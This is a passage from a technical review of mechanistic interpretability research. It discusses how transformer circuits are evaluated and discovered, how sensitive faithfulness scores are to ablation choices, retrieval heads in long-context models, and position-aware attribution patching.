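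A circuit can be faithful and still omit much of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A researcher who finds only one will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness tests for this by removing the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model. For every possible $K$ within the circuit, the following gap should be small:

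$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If $K$ is the one route the researcher knows about, removing it breaks the circuit, but the model can still use the other route, so the gap between them is large. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the gaps were small. They then searched for subsets with larger gaps by adding one head at a time to $K$, and found a gap of 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

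Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter, at least after some other heads are removed. All 26 heads passed this test, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1 percent of its original value.

Faithfulness is the weakest of the three tests. Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the negative and backup name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. The smaller circuit was therefore more faithful, but tests on random subsets of its heads were enough to show that it was incomplete.

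A circuit should also predict how the model behaves on new inputs. Since this one relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before John gives Mary the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name, "John", 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4 percent. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

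### How algorithms choose a circuit

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input, replacing each connection's value in turn with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the corrupted value in place. Otherwise, it restores the connection. The remaining uncorrupted connections form the circuit. ACDC recovered most of the circuits that researchers had already found by hand.

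The order in which ACDC checks connections can affect which ones it keeps. If two connections do the same job, ACDC can discard the one it checks first, and then has to keep the other.

ACDC is also slow, because it tests the connections one by one. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) instead used edge attribution patching (EAP), which keeps the $k$ connections with the largest attribution-patching estimates. EAP fails if the metric is the KL divergence, a common measure of how far the output distribution has moved from the original. The divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every connection gets a score of zero. EAP therefore needs a metric such as the logit difference.

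Neither algorithm determines how big a circuit is. The researcher does, by choosing ACDC's threshold or EAP's $k$.

To compare such methods fairly, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark from IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. They applied each method to models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, wherever it was fast enough to run. For each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them, and measured the faithfulness of each:

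$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the logit difference with only the circuit intact, $m(N)$ is that of the full network, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when everything is ablated. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. One of the benchmark's two summary scores is the average distance of $f$ from 1 across all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The other is the average of $f$ itself, which favours circuits that perform the task well even if they outperform the full model.

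A version of EAP that uses integrated gradients did best on average. On IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, its distance score was 0.02 (lower is better), compared with 0.15 for plain EAP and 0.72 for random circuits. Patching each connection exactly had the best score of any method on GPT-2 small, but it scored 0.49 on IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and because testing each connection alone may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

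*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and discarding components with unstable effects both worked well in a later competition based on the benchmark.

These scores show which methods are better, but not that small circuits are enough to account for a behaviour, because they average over every circuit size up to 100 percent of the connections. In a model with five million connections, a method whose circuits recovered none of the behaviour below 100,000 connections (2 percent) and all of it above that would still score about 0.02.

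### Scores that change with the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. The IOI circuit's original score of 87 percent came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, and keeping each circuit head only at the positions where it is supposed to act. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored the circuit under several reasonable alternatives to this method.

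Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. When token positions were also specified, the median was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Ignoring token positions tended to lower the score, as did replacing ablated values with values from another prompt instead of averages. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

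Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average did not show. Even with one fixed method, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's logit difference was close to zero.

Miller and colleagues explain part of this with a tiny transformer whose weights they compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Whether this connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the ablation, because setting it to zero breaks the model but replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but all three found exactly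 the right circuit when the same ablation was used to define that circuit and to search for it.

One reply to the objection is that the choice of ablation is part of the question. With zero ablation, the IOI circuit has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, whereas with mean ablation it only has to account for the choice between the two names. On this view, different results under the two ablations don't show a flaw in the circuit, because each ablation tests something different.

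This reply works for the choice between zeros and averages, but not for everything that Miller and colleagues found. The score also rose when they used more sentences to compute the averages, and when they calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging, instead of averaging first. Neither choice seems to change the question about the model.

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark pairs every prompt with fixed altered versions. This lets researchers compare methods on the same question, although someone still has to choose that question.

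Results can also vary when the ablation stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effects of connections in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. For a typical connection, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. For EAP's estimates of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

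Méloux and colleagues then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each one. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across models and tasks was 0.56. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have that index if they shared about 72. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.80. Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. In a small Llama model, one combination produced a circuit whose index with the most typical circuit was 0.086. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling exceeds 0.8.

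Some of these circuits were poor, so it isn't surprising that they differ from one another. On IOI, the small Llama model's circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. But instability isn't limited to failed searches. The 0.086 came from a different task, completing a date with a later year, where that circuit disagreed with the model on only 20 percent of prompts.

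### Different circuits for one mechanism

Two circuits could share few connections and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, after which the model should produce the target. The researchers used five conditions: four drew words from different bands of frequency in the training data, and the fifth mixed all four bands. They ran ACDC on three datasets per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

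The circuits looked specialised. Those for rarer words were larger in four of the five models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the connections found for only one band helped that band in particular. They started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The gain on other bands was 81 to 97 percent as large as the gain on the band itself. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no evidence that the model computes differently for different bands.

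A null result like this could mean that the tests were too weak. To check, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that rely on different components, as direct ablation confirmed. The same tests detected the difference.

This partly answers Méloux and colleagues. None of the five Pythia models reached an average index of 0.8 even within a band, yet their circuits were largely interchangeable. Low overlap between circuits therefore doesn't show that a mechanism is unstable or that there are two mechanisms. The same caution applies to Franco and colleagues' finding that IOI traces cluster by prompt format. Makou and colleagues note that nobody tested whether the circuit for one format also works on another.

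The experiment also shows that a circuit's size depends only loosely on the task. ACDC kept 31 percent of the connections in the smallest model and 2.8 percent in the largest. Raising or lowering the threshold by one step changed a circuit's size by a factor of two to three, but barely changed how well band-specific connections helped other bands.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections count as part of it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, even those the algorithm rejected. Keeping them raised accuracy here by up to 85 percentage points. A short list of heads may therefore seem to account for behaviour that depends on thousands of unlisted connections.

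Makou and colleagues chose ACDC over the integrated-gradients version of EAP because, at the same circuit size, EAP recovered only 2 to 15 percent of their larger models' accuracy, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99 percent. EAP ranks connections independently, so the top-ranked ones may not form a path from input to output. Evidently a method can perform best on average, as this version of EAP did in MIB, and still fail on a particular task. Makou and colleagues' circuits treat all token positions alike, so the experiment could not detect differences in where a component acts.

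### The same tasks in Pythia and Qwen2.5

The number of heads that matter may depend on the model's architecture. In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use to save memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. Venkatesh ablated heads one after another, most important first, and counted how many it took to destroy 80 percent of the model's performance. The models appear here in order of size:

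| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Copying from a repeated random sequence | Over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Facts that the model itself knows | 135, 36, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Facts that all three models in the family know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query models concentrate a task in one or two heads, while multi-head models spread it over tens to hundreds. This fits the factual recall results fairly well, though Venkatesh reports one head for the smallest Qwen model in one place and eight in another. It doesn't fit the results for indirect object identification (IOI), where Pythia, a multi-head model, needed only two to five heads. The smallest Pythia model cannot do the copying task, so its result on that task is uninformative.

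The comparison also has serious confounds. The two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would take matched models trained both ways. The factual prompts were also plain sentences for Pythia but questions for Qwen.

Some of the concentration may also come from how ablations are counted. In Qwen2.5-7B, 28 query heads share four sets of keys and values, so disabling one set affects seven query heads but counts as a single ablation.

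In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head for both IOI and facts is in the first layer. A head there might be necessary for processing almost any text. Venkatesh's control for IOI ablated a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. This shows that not every ablation breaks the model, but ablating the first-layer head could still impair the model on every task. Measuring the model's loss on ordinary text after the same ablation would help to show whether it does.

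### Training models to have smaller circuits

Changing how models are trained gives stronger evidence that the task doesn't fix the size of a circuit. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance with everything outside the circuit set to its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

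One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is as small as a single neuron or one channel of a head. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. Ablating each task's circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so these circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

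Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole context, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The circuit has very few components, but every earlier token contributes to the result. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

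Sparsity also seems to make individual weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to reach the most capable systems. They also warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

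Another option, which takes less compute, is to make an existing model's attention sparse. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) added a gate to every link through which a head could read from an earlier token. They then continued training with a penalty on open gates, and increased the penalty whenever the model's prediction loss was below a set limit. GPT-2 small ended up using 0.22 percent of its attention links and OLMo-7B 0.44 percent, with only slightly higher losses than before. At that level, a typical GPT-2 head reads nothing from most positions.

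Draye and colleagues then ranked the heads by patching each one, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads to copy a letter from a repeated string, while the sparse version needed 9. On IOI and other standard tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

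The 61 heads make up 42 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, even though copying is one of the simplest behaviours that researchers study. Ranking heads one at a time may not find the smallest set, so the true minimum could be lower. The sparse model shows that copying doesn't inherently require so many heads.

However, the sparse circuit does not explain the original model. On IOI and the date task, only 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same before and after the extra training. Draye and colleagues say that this training reorganised the computation instead of just removing unused parts.

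Nearly all of this work uses short prompts. Draye and colleagues trained their sparse GPT-2 on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on 512. As a preliminary test of longer contexts, they fine-tuned dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B with a window of 8,192 tokens. The sparse model kept about 0.4 percent of its attention links. It found a planted sentence 91.9 percent of the time and a planted passkey 92.2 percent of the time, compared with 91.8 and 92.5 percent for the dense model. So a model can retrieve distant information through very few links. But they measured only accuracy in this test and did not report how many heads the retrieval needed. They describe interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

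## Attention heads that read distant tokens

Draye and colleagues made a sparse version of Llama that could find a passkey planted in a long text through very few attention links, but they did not report how many heads this took. Other researchers have looked for the heads that retrieve distant information like this, and their results are the best evidence that a cause far back in the text can act through a few components.

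The induction head from the "Aunt Sally" example is the simplest case of a head that reads distant tokens. It can attend to a matching token 8 or 8,000 tokens back, provided the softmax gives that token enough weight. The other head in the mechanism, the previous-token head, is limited to a short distance.

In a long text, a word may have occurred many times before, so a head has to favour one occurrence. Oskin compared the occurrence that the sixteen far-reading heads in Mistral-7B attend to with the one a text-matching rule would pick. In about a tenth of the cases, the two differed and the heads were right. In those cases, the occurrence they attended to usually shared no preceding token with the current passage and usually wasn't the most recent. These heads apparently do more than match repeated strings, although Oskin did not measure how common such occurrences were among the candidates.

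### The needle-in-a-haystack test

Most research on reading distant tokens uses a test that Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The researcher plants one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues used this test to find the heads that fetch the answer, and called them retrieval heads (*Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, 2024).

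They scored each head by how often it copies. Suppose the needle is "Mara hid the spare key under a blue flower pot", and the model repeats this sentence when asked about the key. At each word the model produces, the researcher checks which earlier token the head attends to most. The head gets credit if that token is inside the needle and is the same as the word the model is producing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

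$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Counting one token per word, this needle has ten tokens. A head that copies only "key", "under", "blue" and "pot" scores 4/10, or 0.4.

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests, which used texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and placed the needle at ten depths. A head qualified if its average was at least 0.1. The head in our example would qualify even if it scored 0.4 in half of the tests and zero in the rest.

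An induction head could also get a high score. Once the model has written "Mara hid the", an induction head would attend to "spare", because "spare" follows "the" in the needle. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) distinguishes induction heads, which continue a repeated string, from retrieval heads, which fetch the information needed to answer a question. The score does not always distinguish between these two functions.

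In models from four families, Wu and colleagues found that 3 to 6 percent of heads passed the threshold, which they summarised as less than 5 percent. Between 45 and 73 percent of heads never copied anything from the needle. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, while weaker heads responded only to certain content. Mostly the same heads passed the threshold before and after further training on long texts or conversations, so these heads seem to form during the original training.

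Later counts vary more. Bayram used a simpler detector and found shares from 4.1 percent of heads in Llama 2 to 8.5 percent in OLMo-2. The threshold also varies. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, kept 0.1 for Llama 3.1 but chose 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo 3 after pilot experiments.

The percentage also depends on how a model divides its attention into heads. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, trained small models that had the same number of attention parameters but split them into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. Models with 96 heads able to read the whole text had 7 retrieval heads on average, those with 48 had 8.3, and those with 24 had 6.3. Because the number of retrieval heads hardly changed, their share rose from 7 to 26 percent as the total fell. The "under 5 percent" figure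 therefore partly reflects how many heads the early models had.

### What happens when the heads are removed

A retrieval score measures where a head attends, so Wu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring heads to test whether the model needs them. Masking 50 heads, or about 5 percent, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. One needle was a sentence calling a sandwich in Dolores Park the best thing to do in San Francisco. With some of the retrieval heads masked, the model's answer mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them masked, the answer was fluent but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

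Two studies from 2026 repeated the test on newer models. Bayram hid a random five-character passphrase in passages from books. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, studied vision-language models, which read text and images together. The first two rows of the table are from Bayram and the others are from Li and colleagues:

| Model and task | Nothing masked | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
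|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, find a passphrase | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, find a passphrase | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, find an image | 55% | 35.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions about long documents | 48.2% | 32.2% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, questions about slides | 71.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |

Bayram masked 87 heads in OLMo-2 and 58 in Qwen2.5, in texts of about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. The OLMo-2 result looks completely clear-cut partly because the scoring counts an answer with one wrong character as a complete failure. Bayram also drew the random heads from the whole network instead of matching them to the retrieval heads by layer.

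Bayram ran a gentler experiment with better controls. Many models encode position by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key, some quickly and some slowly as distance increases. Bayram set the 16 slowest of the 128 entries to zero in the 30 strongest retrieval heads of OLMo-2. Recall fell from 100 to 88.5 percent, while perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 0.9 percent. Doing the same to other heads in the same layers had no effect. Removing 32 slow entries reduced recall to 17.5 percent, compared with 98 percent for 32 random entries. The damage is therefore specific to retrieval in OLMo-2, but less so in Qwen2.5-7B, where removing the 16 slowest entries raised perplexity by 10 percent.

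These experiments also show that testing heads one at a time, or in too small a group, can miss their combined effect. Zeroing 16 entries in a single OLMo-2 head never changed the model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B has 101 retrieval heads by Bayram's count. Removing slow entries from the top 30 lowered recall by only 4.5 percentage points, but removing them from the top 51 lowered it by 58.5 points, and from all 101 by 97.5.

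#### Masking at a different length

A head that retrieves information across 8,000 tokens might be useless across 128,000. Li and colleagues tested this by finding such heads at one context length and masking them at another. Since an answer in an image contains no words to copy, they scored each head by how strongly it attends from the question to the relevant text or image, minus its attention to the same content when the question is just "N/A".

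Averaged over six models, the top heads found at 8,000 tokens and at 128,000 tokens overlapped by 71 percent for text and 60 percent for images. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the 58 heads found at 8,000 tokens reduced accuracy in texts of over 100,000 tokens to 9.1 percent for text needles and zero for image needles. Masking the heads found at 128,000 tokens reduced both accuracies to zero in texts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens.

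Heads found at one length also matter at the other. But if Qwen3-VL-8B is typical of the six models, the two lists share more than half of their heads, and those shared heads could account for the whole result. Masking only the heads unique to one list would show whether any of them specialise in short or long distances.

The controls in this study are less reassuring than Bayram's. When Li and colleagues masked 58 random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, accuracy on the image task fell from 55 to 22.8 percent. More than half of the damage in the table might therefore come from removing that many heads from those layers, regardless of what the heads do. Masking too many heads also harms the model generally. When Li and colleagues masked the top 10 percent of heads instead of the top 5 percent, the share of answers that degenerated into repetition rose from 6 to 28 percent.

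Their most convincing experiment leaves the heads in place and blocks only the heads' attention from the question and answer to the needle. Accuracy fell from 100 to 20.6 percent for text and from 55 percent to zero for images. This drop is much harder to explain as general damage, because the heads can still attend to everything else. However, the experiment requires the researcher to know in advance where the relevant information is.

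#### Counting instead of finding

Finding one record in a long text takes only one successful lookup. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead scattered several records through texts of about 10,000 tokens and asked Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count them.

When the models answered immediately, certain heads spread their attention across most of the records at once. Shan and colleagues ablated 32 such heads in Qwen and 6 in Gemma. The answer changed by an average of 54.5 percent of the true count in Qwen and 24.7 percent in Gemma. Ablating random heads from the same layers changed it by 4 percent in Qwen and 6 percent in Gemma.

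When the models reasoned first, they listed the records one at a time, and some heads attended mainly to the next record on the list. Ablating these heads raised the failure rate on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, while ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 10 and 6.7 points. The failure rate on the final count rose by 100 points in both models, but ablating the random heads also raised it by 36.7 and 56.7 points. The evidence that these heads are specifically responsible is therefore stronger for looking up each item than for the final count. The test in Qwen removed 128 heads, 11 percent of the total, so the lookups may depend on more than a few components.

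When a reasoning model gives its answer, it relies on the nearby list it has just written from the distant records, rather than on the records themselves. Erasing Qwen's internal representations of the records at that point left its accuracy at 97 percent, while erasing its representations of the list reduced accuracy to 1 percent.

#### Necessary heads may not be sufficient

These experiments all remove something, so they can show only that the heads are necessary. Bayram says at one point that the masking result shows the heads are sufficient, but a model that fails without 87 heads may also depend on hundreds of other components. Some of them have to process the question before a head can locate the answer, and others may have to turn what the head copies into a sentence.

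To test whether the retrieval heads are sufficient, a researcher could ablate everything else, as in a faithfulness test. They could also copy the heads' outputs from a prompt with the needle into one without it and see whether the model gives the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a full account of the circuit would also require testing the MLP layers and the heads they did not select.

### Retrieval by meaning

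A copy-based score misses any head that reads one word to help produce a different one. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the model is asked which character has been to Paris. A head could help the model produce "Yuki" by attending to "Eiffel Tower", but it would score zero because the two don't match.

To find such heads, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, ignored the model's answer. They measured how much attention goes from the question to the passages that contain the relevant information:

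$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i \in q}\;\sum_{j \in D^*} a^{h}_{ij}$$

Here $q$ is the set of tokens in the question, $D^*$ is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ from token $i$ to token $j$. If a question has four tokens, and a head puts 10, 20, 40 and 50 percent of its attention from those tokens on the relevant passages, its score is the average, 0.3. The artificial needles were also replaced with 70 realistic questions from a test of long-term memory in chat assistants.

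In Llama 3.1 8B, only 8 of the top 32 query-focused heads were also among the top 32 by the copy score. Masking the query-focused heads made the model fail the needle test almost completely, while masking the copying heads reduced performance much less. This is surprising because the copying heads were identified using the needle test. The copy score evidently misses important heads even when the task is to copy.

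But different detectors select different retrieval heads, and no single list is correct. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) introduced another detector, whose top eight heads in Llama 3.1 8B include three of the query-focused top eight and none of the top eight from the needle test. Bayram compared two detectors on Qwen2.5-7B, and the sets they selected for one experiment had a Jaccard index of only 0.14. Yet removing the slow entries from either set lowered recall by more than 90 percentage points. Two lists can differ greatly and both contain heads that the model needs, as with the circuits that Makou and colleagues compared.

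The choice of detector can also make a control fail. In Mistral-7B, removing slow entries from heads chosen by Bayram's simpler detector lowered recall by about 20 percentage points, but removing them from other heads in the same layers lowered it by about 40. With heads chosen by a stricter copying score, the removal reduced recall to zero, and removing slow entries from the control heads had no effect. The simpler detector had presumably left some of the important heads in the control group.

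Query-focused scores can make the opposite mistake and include heads that contribute nothing. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives the example of a head that puts 30 percent of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but whose output doesn't raise the logit of "Yuki". The paper's method also accounts for the OV circuit, so it considers what a head writes as well as where it reads. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked heads in vision-language models by how well they point to the right image and by how much recoverable information they write about it. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 on both rankings.

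Even when the wording differs, a needle is an easy case because all the relevant information is in one place. In one example from *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026), a retrieval head gave 96.6 percent of its attention to two tokens on a needle question. In another, the current token was "Galápagos", and 90 percent of the attention was spread over about 8,000 tokens, many of them on related subjects. One head can therefore draw on thousands of distant tokens, and changing any one of them might have no visible effect. Success on needle tests provides little evidence about how to find causes spread over so many tokens.

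The heads that retrieve information may also change while the model writes an answer. According to *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026), different heads retrieve at different steps, and other heads cannot replace the ones active at a given step. A list of heads based on scores averaged over whole answers could miss one that is crucial for a single word.

### Do early layers read only nearby tokens?

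Retrieval heads tend to be in the middle and later layers. The sixteen far-reading heads in Mistral-7B are mostly in layers 15 to 22 of 32, and the heads that Qwen3-8B uses to count without reasoning are mainly in layers 22 to 29 of 36. Perhaps early layers process nearby text and later layers process distant text. If so, a researcher studying a long-range behaviour could ignore much of the network.

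In 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind suspected that roughly the first 10 to 20 percent of a language model's layers specialise in local processing, such as assembling words from fragments, and that information from more than about ten tokens back comes in later. To test this, they ran a model on ordinary text and recorded the residual stream at a token. Then they deleted everything except the last few tokens, ran the model again and compared the two streams at each layer. If early layers read only nearby tokens, the streams should be almost identical in those layers and diverge later.

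They subtracted the average stream, so that what all tokens have in common would not inflate the result, and then measured the match with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. With five tokens left, similarity fell gradually over about the first ten layers and then levelled off at a much lower value. Even in the early layers it was below 1, and with ten tokens left it was usually still clearly below 1. The team called this a soft specialisation.

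After the first layer alone, deleting all but ten tokens had little effect on most ordinary words and word fragments, but a larger effect on punctuation and common words such as "the". One of the team's guesses is that punctuation marks collect information about the text before them, which they could then pass to later tokens.

A commenter objected that the plot showed no specialisation by range. The curves for five and ten remaining tokens fell almost in parallel, which suggests that the model reads tokens five to ten places back in the same layers as closer ones. Most of the fall happened in early layers, so those layers seemed to read tokens more than ten places back as well.

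One of the post's authors replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within the same sentence. The claim was that early layers attend less to text 100 tokens back, and parallel curves are consistent with that. The commenter then asked why the plot left out longer excerpts and suggested measuring how far back each head attends.

The commenter has the stronger argument. If "local" means within a sentence, a comparison of five and ten tokens cannot test the claim, and the experiment would need excerpts of 100 tokens or more. The comparison does show that nearby tokens account for most of the early stream and that more distant tokens already have some influence on it.

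Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that range and depth are related, at least among heads that retrieve images. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the average layer was 33 for heads they found only at 8,000 tokens and 52 for heads they found only at 128,000. Both groups are well past the early layers, so this doesn't support the original hypothesis. Nobody masked the two groups separately.

In some newer models, the division between local and long-range heads is part of the design. Three out of four layers in the models that Tokui and colleagues trained can read only the last 512 tokens, so any head that reads further back in a single step has to be in one of the remaining layers.

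## Effects that depend on token position

Retrieval heads suggest a problem with premise 3, that a researcher can assign an effect to a component without tracking token positions. A retrieval head copies from a planted sentence only while the model writes the answer, and it may contribute nothing at thousands of other positions in the same document. A single score for the whole prompt combines the head's effects at all these positions.

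### What a single score hides

Adding up a connection's effects over positions can hide large effects, because opposite effects cancel. For example, if patching a connection changes the logit difference by +5 at one position and −5 at another, the sum is 0 and the connection is left out of the circuit. This could happen with a head that copies names, because copying "Mary" helps the prediction and copying "John" hurts it.

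When effects are summed across positions, many small effects can outrank one large one. A connection with an effect of 0.5 at each of 14 positions has a total of 7, so it ranks above a connection with an effect of 5 at the one position where a crucial step happens and 0 everywhere else.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. They scored the connections with edge attribution patching (EAP) and then ranked them in several ways. To measure cancellation, they compared a ranking that ignores the signs of the effects with one that lets positive and negative effects offset each other across positions. To measure overestimation, they compared the sum of a connection's effects, again ignoring signs, with its largest effect at any single position. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to three different subsets of the data. The table shows how much the lists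 of top connections differed:

| Connections on the list | Cancellation | Control | Overestimation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% | 17.5% | 3.6% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

Ignoring token position replaces about one in six of the connections ranked most important, roughly four times as many as chance variation in the data would. But IOI prompts are only about 15 tokens long, and effects can cancel or add up over many more positions in a long document.

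The second problem isn't always an error. If a connection does contribute a little at 14 positions, 7 is its correct total, but that total is misleading if the researcher wants to know where the crucial step happens.

### Scoring each position separately

Haklay and colleagues' solution is position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). For connections within one position, the ordinary EAP formula still works, and PEAP simply applies it at each position separately. Connections between positions run through attention, so they need extra steps. When a head at position $t$ reads position $j$, the result depends on the query at $t$, the key at $j$ and the value at $j$. PEAP patches these one at a time:

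1. Value: replace the value at $j$ with the one from the corrupted prompt, and keep the attention weights as they were.
2. Key: replace the key at $j$, recalculate the head's score for $j$, and apply the softmax again.
3. Query: replace the query at $t$, but only in the score for $j$, and apply the softmax again.

Each patch gives a new head output, $z_t^*$, in place of the original $z_t$. The gradient then gives an estimate of how much this changes the metric $m$:

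$$m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{clean}} \approx (z_t^* - z_t)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_t}$$

Only this last step is an approximation. Like AtP*, PEAP recalculates the softmax exactly, so it avoids the errors that saturated attention causes.

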